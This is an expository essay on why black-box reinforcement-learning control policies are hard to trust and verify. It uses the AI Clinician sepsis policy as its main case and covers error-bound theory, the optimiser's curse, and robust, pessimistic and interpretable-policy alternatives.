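# Why black-box control policies are hard to trust and verify in medicine, finance and engineering

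## Sequential decisions, black-box policies and three arguments for interpretable ones

In a sequential decision problem, each decision changes the situation the next one has to deal with. A doctor who adjusts a patient's drugs every few hours faces such a problem, as does a trader who sells a large holding piece by piece or an engineer who keeps a power plant within its limits. A control policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation that can arise in the problem. People have long written control policies by hand. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding them by computer, in which an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest total reward, a numerical score. The resulting policies are often large neural networks or other black boxes, structures whose path from input to action a person cannot follow.

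In *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues (2012) observed that reinforcement learning had trouble moving from the laboratory into real use, and suggested that the black-box nature of its policies might be one reason. They gave three arguments for preferring policies that people can understand. The arguments take up one paragraph of the introduction, and the rest of the paper, which searches for good policies among short formulas, does not test them. Whether they hold depends on facts about models, data, people and institutions. Sepsis treatment is a good case for examining those facts, because researchers have derived treatment policies from hospital records and then disagreed sharply about the result.

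### Sepsis care as a Markov decision process

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids to restore blood volume, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, to raise blood pressure. In septic shock, fluids alone no longer keep the pressure up, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety. Under the traditional protocol it describes, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement, and start vasopressors if the shock persists. Specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments and whether one pressure target suits every patient.

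The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, here summaries of the patient's condition, and a set of actions, here the doses a clinician can order. Transition probabilities give the chance that a patient in state s who receives dose a will be in state s′ at the next decision. Rewards are numbers that score what happens. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Two patients with the same readings therefore have the same prospects in the model, even if one has been stable for a day and the other has been getting worse for an hour, unless the modeller includes that history in the state.

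A policy π maps each state to an action. Its performance is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all the courses the illness might take under the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the same sum from that state onwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J.

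The sum matters because the best immediate step may not be part of the best overall course. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives the example of a traveller in a road network who always heads for the nearest junction and so misses the shortest route. Similarly, in sepsis, a large dose of fluid can improve a patient's blood pressure the same afternoon but harm the organs by the end of the week.

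### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used this description to compute a treatment policy in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded decisions and outcomes without trying out any actions. Their records covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis and came from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. The behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data, was whatever the clinicians there had done.

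The researchers divided each record, which covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory values and age. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states, and two further states represented death and discharge. The researchers defined each action by the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a step. They divided each of these into five levels, none and four bands of increasing dose, which gave 25 possible actions.

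They estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors had given a certain combination 50 times in some state, and 20 of those patients were in state s′ four hours later, the probability would be 0.4. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the policy to treatments that clinicians had used with some frequency. The reward at the end of the record was +100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after admission and −100 for one who had died, with no intermediate rewards. They set the discount factor to 0.99, so a reward fourteen steps away, or a little over two days, counted for about 87% of its full value.

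The team then used policy iteration, a standard procedure that starts from a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. They built 500 models from different samples of the data and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

The researchers then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. Nobody had used the policy to treat these patients, so its value had to be estimated by off-policy evaluation, which predicts how a new policy would perform from data that the behaviour policy produced. The estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to +100. Ignoring the discount, these values correspond roughly to survival rates of 92% and 78%; including it raises both figures.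 Taken literally, the estimates mean that the policy would prevent well over half of the deaths, in a disease for which, according to the paper, attempts at new treatments had failed uniformly for a decade or more. An effect that large is as much a reason to examine the estimation method as the policy.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality in the second database was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. They reported that, on average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and that patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. They described the recommendations as "clinically interpretable". They also wrote that the system would need prospective trials, and repeated this more forcefully after criticism. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician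 and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct drug doses.

### Black boxes, interpretable policies and explanations after the fact

An interpretable policy is one short and plain enough for a person to work out its action by hand. The traditional sepsis protocol is interpretable, and so is most of the automatic control in heavy industry. A PID controller corrects a process in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing, so three numbers define it. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were PID controllers. The paper adds that PID controllers are linear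 and do not plan ahead, which is why engineers look to reinforcement learning.

The policy that Raghu and colleagues trained for the same sepsis problem is at the other end, because no clinician could retrace its calculations. It also chooses among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes it as a deep neural network that takes the patient's data and estimates the value of each dose combination.

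The AI Clinician is harder to classify, because it contains no neural network and its policy is a table of 750 rows with one dose combination in each. But for a doctor at the bedside it is still a black box. To find the right row, a person would have to compare the patient with 750 cluster centres on as many as 48 variables, which takes up to 36,000 subtractions for one decision. Even then, the doctor still wouldn't know why patients in that cluster should get that dose.

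Komorowski and colleagues offered interpretability in the form of a post-hoc explanation, an account of a policy's decisions that a separate method produces afterwards. They trained random forests, a type of prediction model, to predict when the policy would give each drug, and ranked the variables by how much they helped the prediction. The ranking looked medically sensible. In their 2019 reply, they agreed with their critics that such a ranking "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient". A doctor can learn from it which measurements matter across thousands of cases, but not why a particular patient should have more noradrenaline now.

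An explanation of this sort can also sound right but be wrong. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model describes the strategy in words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so its descriptions may be plausible without reflecting how the first model chose. An interpretable policy avoids this problem because the rule that a person reads is the rule that produces the action.

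Arguments for interpretability appeal to both trust and verification, which are different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system trusted when it has the confidence of its users. Verifying a policy means establishing that it has a stated property, such as never ordering the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with normal blood pressure, whatever its users believe. Doctors may trust an unverified policy because its explanations read well, and a computer may verify a property of a network that nobody understands. Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and interpretability would serve no purpose.

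### The three arguments

One argument for interpretable policies starts from uncertainty about the system model, which in sepsis means the states and transition probabilities. Maes and colleagues argue that when people are uncertain about this model, even an algorithm with strong theoretical guarantees may produce doubtful results. They suggest that being able to "understand" the policy might reduce this lack of trust to some extent. They do not claim that an understandable policy would perform better under a wrong model.

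For this to work, a person who reads the policy must be able to recognise the signs of a bad model. Sometimes that is easy. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk. The pattern was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them. Any doctor who saw "asthma lowers the risk" written out would question it.

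The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors is a harder case. A specialist can understand the recommendation and still not know whether it is a discovery or an artefact of the data. Komorowski and colleagues rejected existing practice as the gold standard because an algorithm may point to treatments that are new or rare. They are right that a policy that always agreed with doctors would be of little use. But this means that disagreement with a doctor's expectations, the main signal a reader has, is not enough to tell errors from improvements. Reading a policy is therefore most useful for catching errors where medical knowledge is already firm.

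In the argument from an arbitrary formulation, Maes and colleagues write that turning a real task into an MDP involves arbitrary choices that may be somewhat disconnected from reality. The real goal is therefore a policy with desirable properties rather than the optimum of the MDP. Such properties are generally much harder to establish for a black box than for an interpretable policy.

Designing a treatment policy for sepsis involves choosing a reward and a time step. The AI Clinician paper bases its reward on survival at 90 days rather than good blood pressure, because several trials had found that treatments which improve short-term readings can worsen survival. It calls its four-hour steps "quite coarse" but defends them as a compromise with the available data. Another team could defend two-hour steps equally well, or a reward that also counts lasting organ damage. These are modeling choices,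 not facts about the patient. A hospital would want to know whether sicker patients ever get less support than healthier ones, or whether a trivial change in one reading can make the dose jump, rather than whether the policy is optimal for 750 clusters and a discount factor of 0.99.

One half of this argument can hold without the other. Even if the formulation is arbitrary, the black box loses its disadvantage if a computer can check the desired properties of a neural network directly. The argument also depends on somebody being able to state those properties. If nobody can, a policy that a person can read has an advantage that no checking tool provides, because readers sometimes notice faults they had not thought to look for.

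The argument from human understanding is that the decisions of a policy in use may raise issues outside engineering, which may require that humans can understand the decision process. Maes and colleagues list ethical, ideological and political issues, and consider this requirement especially likely in medicine, where patients' health is at stake. The argument would hold even with a perfect model and an ideal reward. A family that asks why the doctors withheld fluid is owed an answer even if withholding it was correct. The argument leaves open who must understand the process and how much, though a patient, a nurse and a regulator need different explanations.

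Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from a single source, an incomplete formalisation of the problem. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the drugs. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify uncertainty about a missile's position and calculate with it, whereas incompleteness leaves a bias of unknown size.

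Their distinction divides the argument from a doubtful model into two cases. If only thirty patients in the records ever received some dose in some state, the estimated probabilities are imprecise, but statistical methods can measure the imprecision, and an algorithm can take it into account without anyone reading the policy. If doctors instead gave the dose to patients who looked ill in a way that was not recorded, the estimates are off by an amount that cannot be determined from the data, and a person who knows the ward may be the only available check. The case for reading the policy is much stronger in this second situation. The argument from an arbitrary formulation always concerns incompleteness.

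Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied a problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of their examples. A sepsis policy that has never treated a patient meets neither condition. Successful trials could bring it closer to the second, and the arguments about models and formulations would then be much weaker.

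### How to measure interpretability

Maes and colleagues needed a definition that a computer could use, and borrowed one from Kolmogorov complexity, the study of how briefly one can describe an object. Choose a language L in which to write policies. The complexity of a policy π is the number of symbols in its shortest description d in that language:

κ_L(π) = min |d|, over all descriptions d of π in L

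A policy is interpretable relative to L if this number is small. The paper's own language consists of formulas that give each available action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The formulas combine the problem's variables and the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 using elementary operations such as addition, division, square root and logarithm.

In one test problem, a point moves along a line with position y and velocity v, and the controller must choose a push a of either −1 or +1. The search returned (−y − v)a, which is six symbols long. Since a can only be −1 or +1, the controller pushes in the negative direction when y + v is positive and in the positive direction otherwise. Anybody can apply this rule and easily see what it does for every position and velocity.

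The weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the measure depends on the language used to write the policy. The same rule cannot be written exactly as a decision tree that compares one variable at a time with a fixed number, because the boundary y + v = 0 is diagonal and such a tree can only approximate it in steps. Conversely, "Start vasopressors if the pressure is below 65" is a tree with a single question, but in the formula language the number 65 alone takes seven symbols, for instance 5 × (2 × 5 + 3), which exceeds the paper's limit of six for a whole policy. Each language makes some policies look simple, and the mathematics cannot determine which one an intensive-care doctor thinks in.

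A symbol count also leaves out some of what a person needs in order to use a rule. For the choice among four HIV drug combinations, the search found √E′ / ln(T₁′), where E′ is the concentration of the immune cells that fight the virus and T₁′ that of the healthy cells it attacks. The paper's medical interpretation is sensible: strengthen the immune response without adding too many targets for the virus. The formula has only five symbols, but the primes mark concentrations at the next time step, so anyone applying it must first simulate the effect of every drug combination. The formula is short because the count excludes the simulator, which is the part to worry about according to the argument from a doubtful model.

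Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. By this standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a linear model with thousands of terms or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability may refer to the whole model or only to the calculation behind one output. In a decision tree ten questions deep, one patient's path takes ten answers, but the whole tree can have 1,024 endpoints. A doctor needs only the path to explain one dose to a patient, so the path is enough for the argument from human understanding. Showing that the policy never takes a particular action requires checking the whole tree, which may be far too large to review by eye.

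Lipton wrote mainly about predictive models. Policies add a further difficulty, because working out today's dose by hand does not show where a week of such doses will lead. That depends on how the patient responds.

Researchers can test simulatability on people. In a task Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. They place such tests between experiments with real experts on real tasks, which are the most convincing but costly, and formal stand-ins such as symbol counts, which need no human subjects but make sense only once someone has shown that they track human understanding. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a test with people, a survey that measured how often they correctly answered multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas. Stand-ins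 are still common, however. Hein and colleagues say that they first declare a class of policies interpretable and then optimise within it, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) secures simulatability by limiting the depth of its decision trees.

### Which evidence bears on which argument

The argument from a doubtful model first needs theory to show whether the best policy for an estimated model can perform poorly in reality, and how poorly. Patient records are then relevant to how wrong the model may be, particularly because of hidden confounding, the distortion that arises when an unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

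The most direct way to test the argument from an arbitrary formulation is to repeat an analysis with other defensible choices. If the recommended doses barely change, the arbitrariness is harmless. The argument also claims that desirable properties are harder to establish for a black box. Whether that is true depends on the tools available, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system, can confirm or refute the claim for one type of policy at a time.

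The argument from human understanding depends on people and rules. Experiments can show whether clinicians who see the reasons for a policy's decisions make better decisions themselves or merely feel more confident. The experience of hospitals, banks and plants shows whether working policies had to be understandable before anyone would use them. What patients and regulators may demand is a question of law and ethics that experiments cannot settle.

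Benchmarks are relevant to all three arguments because they measure how much performance is lost when a policy has to be interpretable. In sepsis treatment, that loss would mean more deaths, and a benchmark can only suggest how many there might be.

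## Theory: why the best policy for an uncertain model can be a poor one

Policy iteration and similar algorithms find the best policy for a model that researchers have estimated from data. If the estimated probabilities are slightly off, the policy may still be good, or it may be worse than what doctors already do. Theory limits how much worse it can be, and the proofs show where the loss comes from. The proofs also help settle whether an interpretable policy offers any protection against this loss.

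### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of a step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. If V is the true value of a policy and V̂ its value in the model, then

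|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. The AI Clinician's discount factor γ is 0.99, so its effective horizon is 100 steps. The formula multiplies reward errors by the horizon, but transition errors by about half the horizon squared, because a wrong transition puts the simulated patient in the wrong state for all the steps that follow.

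Suppose that at every step the model gives one percentage point of probability to the wrong state. One state's probability is then 0.01 too high and another's is 0.01 too low, so ε_T is 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the lemma allows an error of 99 in a value that cannot exceed 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr showed that this is too gloomy. The usual proof lets the model misplace the same probability again and again, although a simulated patient who has already left the real path cannot leave it a second time. They tracked the overlap between the real and the modelled distribution of states instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, which leads to

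|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, the limit falls from 99 to just under 50. Nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of models that reaches it exactly. In one model the patient stays in a good state forever, and in the other the patient has a small probability of moving to a worthless state at each step.

A sepsis record is much shorter, with at most 18 four-hour steps in 72 hours, and only the final outcome counts. For outcomes scored between 0 and 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that, apart from mistakes in scoring the outcome, the error is at most the number of steps times the error per step. One misplaced percentage point of probability per step can therefore shift the predicted survival rate by up to 18 points, or 16.5 with the overlap argument. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage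 over the doctors was about 14 points. An error of one point per step is also optimistic, because if 20 of 50 patients moved to a certain state, the estimated probability of 0.4 has a standard error of about 7 points.

Descriptions of the lemma differ on how quickly errors grow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic in the horizon, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it linear. Both can be right, because the maximum total reward also grows with the horizon, and the error grows linearly as a share of that maximum. The note adds that linear growth is the best possible in general for almost any algorithm that learns from single transitions. This includes methods that estimate the value of actions directly, without building a model, so a neural network trained that way has the same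 problem.

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two models. What matters to a hospital is how much it loses by using π̂, the best policy for the model, instead of π*, the best policy in reality. Lobel and Parr split this loss into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since π̂ is the best policy in the model. The other two brackets are value errors, which the lemma bounds, so the loss is at most twice the largest value error. In the sepsis example, this bound is 33 percentage points of survival.

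These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. For a policy chosen without looking at the data, such as a hospital's existing protocol, random errors partly cancel because the model overestimates the value of some states and underestimates that of others. The errors cancel much less for an optimised policy, as the last bracket suggests, because the algorithm picked π̂ for its high V̂(π̂).

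### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when analysts choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to be chosen when chance has pushed its estimate up.

Suppose doctors can choose among 25 treatments for a given patient state, all with a true survival rate of 0.80, and an analyst estimates each rate from 50 patients. Each estimate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. The highest of the 25 estimates will on average be nearly two standard errors above the true rate, at about 0.90. The analyst would report that the best treatment halves mortality, from 20% to 10%, even though all 25 are equally effective.

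Differences between the true values weaken the effect, but only gradually. Smith and Winkler's example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are one unit apart, it is 0.54, and the analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

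With 25 equally good treatments, the analyst is disappointed but no patient is worse off. Patients suffer when a bad treatment is also rare. If only five patients received a treatment with a true survival rate of 0.70, there is about a 17% chance that all five survived and the treatment looks perfect. If a state has ten such treatments, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 84%, and that treatment will rank above any sound treatment that 50 patients received unless all 50 survived. The AI Clinician required at least five occurrences per transition, which excludes the smallest counts but still allows counts of five.

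In a sequential problem, the inflated values also spread to earlier actions. An algorithm computes a state's value from the action that looks best there, so it tends to overestimate both the state and the actions that lead to it.

The curse doesn't directly explain why the AI Clinician scored so well in its main test. That estimate came from a second database that wasn't used to choose the policy, and testing on fresh data removes the inflation that comes from selection. But it doesn't correct the policy, which still recommends any dose it chose because patients given that dose in the first database happened to do well.

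Smith and Winkler suggest that the curse may be one reason why decision makers are sceptical of such analyses. They propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge and gives the estimate less weight the less data it rests on. Suppose earlier experience suggests that survival rates vary between treatments with a standard deviation of two percentage points around 0.80. A treatment with an observed rate of 0.90 among 50 patients then has its estimate adjusted to about 0.81. The treatment that all five of its patients survived gets slightly more than 0.80 and no longer ranks first. Maes and colleagues hoped that understanding a policy would reduce distrust of the algorithm's results. Some of that distrust is justified, and the Bayesian adjustment addresses it without anyone having to read the policy.

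### Counting the policies

An algorithm that searches for a whole policy chooses among far more than 25 options. A model with 716 states, slightly smaller than the AI Clinician's, and 25 possible doses in each state has 25⁷¹⁶ possible policies. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out how the loss from using an estimated model depends on the number of policies the algorithm can choose from.

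People often plan with a discount factor γ that is lower than the true one, γ_eval, to save computation. Jiang and colleagues found that a lower factor can also produce a better policy when data are scarce, and explained this by counting policies. For fixed states, actions and rewards, let Π be the set of policies that would be optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so Π contains a single policy unless there are ties. The set can only grow as γ rises, and except in trivial cases it eventually has at least |A|^(|S| − 2) of the |A|^|S| possible deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

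Their theorem assumes that the rewards are known and that the data contain n observed transitions for every combination of state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is then at most

(γ_eval − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n) )

R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the noise term, which shrinks with more data and grows with the number of policies.

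The proof starts from the result of the three-bracket argument, that the loss is at most twice the largest value error among the policies in Π. Each value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, where a one-step error is the gap between an average over n observations and its true mean. For a single state, action and policy, the probability of a large gap shrinks exponentially as n grows, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages. The guarantee must hold for all |S||A||Π| combinations at once, so the proof adds up their probabilities of failure. Because each probability shrinks exponentially, the number of combinations affects the bound only through its logarithm.

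Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions each, using 5 to 50 short trajectories as data. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the factor that gave the best policy was on average much lower, and it rose with more data. So the overfitting does occur, at least in small artificial problems.

They did not apply their theorem to interpretable policies, but the proof does not depend on why the set of policies is small. If researchers fix a set of policies before they see the data and then pick the one with the highest value in the estimated model, the same steps limit how far their choice can fall short of the best policy in the set.

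Decision trees of depth 3 are such a set. A full tree has seven questions and eight endpoints. With 47 features and ten thresholds for each, there are 470 options for each of the seven questions, and each endpoint can have any of the 25 doses. This gives 470⁷ × 25⁸ trees, with a natural logarithm of about 69, compared with about 2,305 for all policies. If δ is 0.05, the factor 2|S||A|/δ adds 13.5 to both logarithms, so the noise term for the trees is smaller by a factor of √(2,318/82), or about 5.3. To get the same reduction without restricting the policy, researchers would need 28 times as many patients.

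In exchange, they give up any performance advantage the best unrestricted policy has over the best tree. The theorem does not limit the size of that advantage, which has to be measured for each problem.

The factor of five applies to a guarantee, and that guarantee is extremely loose. With γ = 0.99 and 50 observations of every dose in every state, the noise term for trees is about 180 times the highest possible value of any policy. Reducing the noise term to a tenth of that highest value would take about 165 million observations of every dose in every state. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computed the same bound for a class of random MDPs. With fewer than 50,000 samples, the bound was lowest at γ = 0, which would mean ignoring the future, even though intermediate discount factors worked best in experiments.

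Whether the number of policies appears in the limit also depends on the method of proof. If the proof compares the two models only on the value function of the truly optimal policy, the logarithm contains just the numbers of states and actions, but the noise term has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator instead of (1 − γ)². This makes the limit worse for γ = 0.99 and slightly better for γ = 0.9. So we should not expect trees to overfit exactly five times less in practice.

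How much the errors matter also depends on the problem. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) gives a bound that accounts for how strongly actions affect transitions and is tighter when the estimated model is of a certain quality. When actions hardly affect transitions, estimation errors do little damage. If this were true of sepsis treatment, a badly chosen dose would be fairly harmless, but a better policy would also have little to offer.

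The noise term depends on the number of candidate policies, not on whether anyone can understand them. Suppose somebody generates 1,000 neural networks at random, stores them, and later uses patient data to choose one. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so the noise term is about half that of the trees, even though no one can follow how any of the networks works. The networks would probably all perform very badly, which is the other side of the trade-off. Lowering the discount factor also shrinks the set of candidates without making any of them easier to understand.

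Conversely, a family of policies can be readable and still be large. With a tree of depth 8, a doctor would need to answer only eight questions to find a patient's dose. But there are more possible trees of that depth than there are policies for 716 states, so restricting the search to trees no longer reduces the noise term. The theory supports choosing from a small number of candidate policies, which overlaps with choosing interpretable ones when the trees or formulas are very small.

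### Remedies that need no readable policy

If the trouble is an uncertain model, one can also tell the algorithm about the uncertainty. Robust MDPs, which Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed, replace each estimated distribution of next states with a set P(s, a) of distributions that are compatible with the data. The policy should do as well as possible if the worst member of each set is the true one:

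V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

As long as the set of possible distributions for one state and action does not depend on which distributions hold for other states and actions, the usual step-by-step methods for solving an MDP still work.

If 80% of 500 patients given dose A survived, and 90% of ten patients given dose B survived, an ordinary algorithm chooses B. If the sets extend two standard errors below each estimate, the worst cases are about 76% for A and 71% for B, so the robust policy chooses A. But the robust policy can be too cautious because the method assumes the worst in every state at once. Over 18 steps, the data may make that combination very improbable. Analysts can make the sets smaller, but this reduces the protection.

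There are often several complete models of the same disease, each based on a different group of patients. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton proposed multi-model MDPs, in which they give each model a weight and look for the single policy with the highest weighted average performance. The result differs from that of the simpler method, averaging the transition probabilities first, because one model is assumed to be right for the whole illness rather than for one step at a time. If patients survive each of ten steps with probability 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in the other, the average chance of surviving all ten is about 17%. Averaging the probabilities to 0.7 first gives only 3%. The multi-model approach is less dominated by extreme cases than the robust approach, but it can't account for errors that all the models share.

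Pessimistic offline learning lowers an action's estimated value more when there are fewer data on it, for example by c/√n for an action with n observations. In the choice between A and B, a value of c above about 0.37 changes the choice to A. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives one reason to distrust unfamiliar actions in its second version of the simulation lemma. This version has one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy, so the further a policy departs from what the doctors did, the weaker the guarantee. Komorowski and colleagues used a limited form of pessimism when they dropped rare transitions and selected their final policy by a lower confidence bound.

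Komorowski and colleagues wanted to find treatments that doctors rarely use. Pessimism makes this harder, because a pessimistic algorithm recommends such a treatment only if its advantage outweighs the penalty.

All these methods can produce a policy in the form of a large table or a neural network, so they offer an alternative to making policies interpretable. They protect against having too few patients more systematically than a human reader can, because a reader cannot tell from a policy whether a dose is based on five cases or five hundred. But researchers usually derive the sets and penalties from the number of observations, and having many observations does not protect against hidden confounding. The only check for confounding may still be a person who knows the ward, and that person has to be able to read the policy.

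### Several near-optimal actions

A policy may also leave part of the decision to the doctor. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) proposed policies that offer a set of actions in each state instead of one. They call such a policy ε-optimal if its value in every state is at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value, whichever of the offered actions the user picks at each step.

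Small losses at successive steps add up, so a policy that allows every action within, say, 2% of the best one in each state can lose more than 2% overall. Allowing an extra action in one state can also rule out extra actions in another. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore compute the value of each set of actions assuming the user always picks the worst one, and search for the largest policy that still meets the limit.

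They tried this on data from a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression, who could go through up to four rounds of treatment. The state consisted of the round and one of four bands of symptom severity. There were 19 treatments, and the reward was 1 for remission. In the second round, the strictly optimal policy had one treatment for each band. When the researchers allowed a loss of up to 2%, there were four treatments for the mildest band and two or three for each of the others. A doctor could then choose by side effects, cost or the patient's wishes, which the model leaves out. This partly answers the objection that the formulation is arbitrary, since the reward no longer determines everything.

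Milani Fard and Pineau tested how people use such options in a game, because experiments with physicians would have been too costly. Players recruited online had ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could. Some were given hints, which were highlighted words from an ε-optimal policy with ε = 0.1. For the target "marriage", the computer alone averaged 1.88 pages, unaided players 1.94 and players with hints 2.63. The hints also produced statistically significant gains for "military" and "book". For "animal", the computer did clearly worse than people, averaging 2.50 pages against their 3.18, and the hints made no significant difference.

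The 2% and 10% limits hold only within the model, so if the model is poor, the whole set of options may be poor. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest a different set, made up of all the actions that the data cannot distinguish from the best one, but leave it to future work. Such a set would let a doctor see where the evidence is too weak to decide between actions, but the doctor would still need some basis for choosing among them.

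### Simple policies among many good ones

In prediction, the Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that approximates this set for small decision trees. They report that it regularly recovers almost all of the set with far less time and memory than earlier methods. Users can then choose a tree that fits their knowledge of the field.

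Semenova, Rudin and colleagues have argued that noisy problems tend to have large Rashomon sets, and that large sets are likely to contain simple models. When patients with identical readings have different outcomes for unrecorded reasons, no model can predict those differences, however complex it is. The best achievable accuracy is then modest, many models come close to it, and some of them are probably simple. If this carried over to policies, choosing only among small trees would reduce the noise term, often with little loss in performance. Sepsis would be a promising case, because its outcomes are very noisy.

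One difficulty is that noise makes models hard to tell apart even when some are better than others. With 50 patients per treatment, the difference between two estimated survival rates has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a treatment with a survival rate four points below the best can easily appear near-optimal. A second difficulty arises only in sequences of decisions, where small losses can add up. A tree that lowers survival by half a percentage point at each decision looks harmless, but over 18 decisions it may lower survival by up to nine points.

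Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the Rashomon effect for policies more narrowly, as identical behaviour with different internal structure. They computed an optimal policy for a known model and trained several neural networks to copy it, each from a different random start. They used a model checker, a program that computes the exact behaviour of a system in a mathematical model, to confirm which networks behaved identically, and then compared how strongly each relied on the different inputs. They found networks that behaved identically but relied on the inputs differently, and combinations of these networks withstood changes in the environment better than single networks did. All of them are neural networks, so the result is not evidence that simple near-optimal policies exist.

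The finding matters more for post-hoc explanations. In an example from Gross and colleagues, fuel level may be the most important input for one policy and position for another, although both policies take the same action in every state. A ranking of inputs, like the one Komorowski and colleagues produced with random forests, may therefore depend on the particular network or method as much as on the decisions it is meant to explain.

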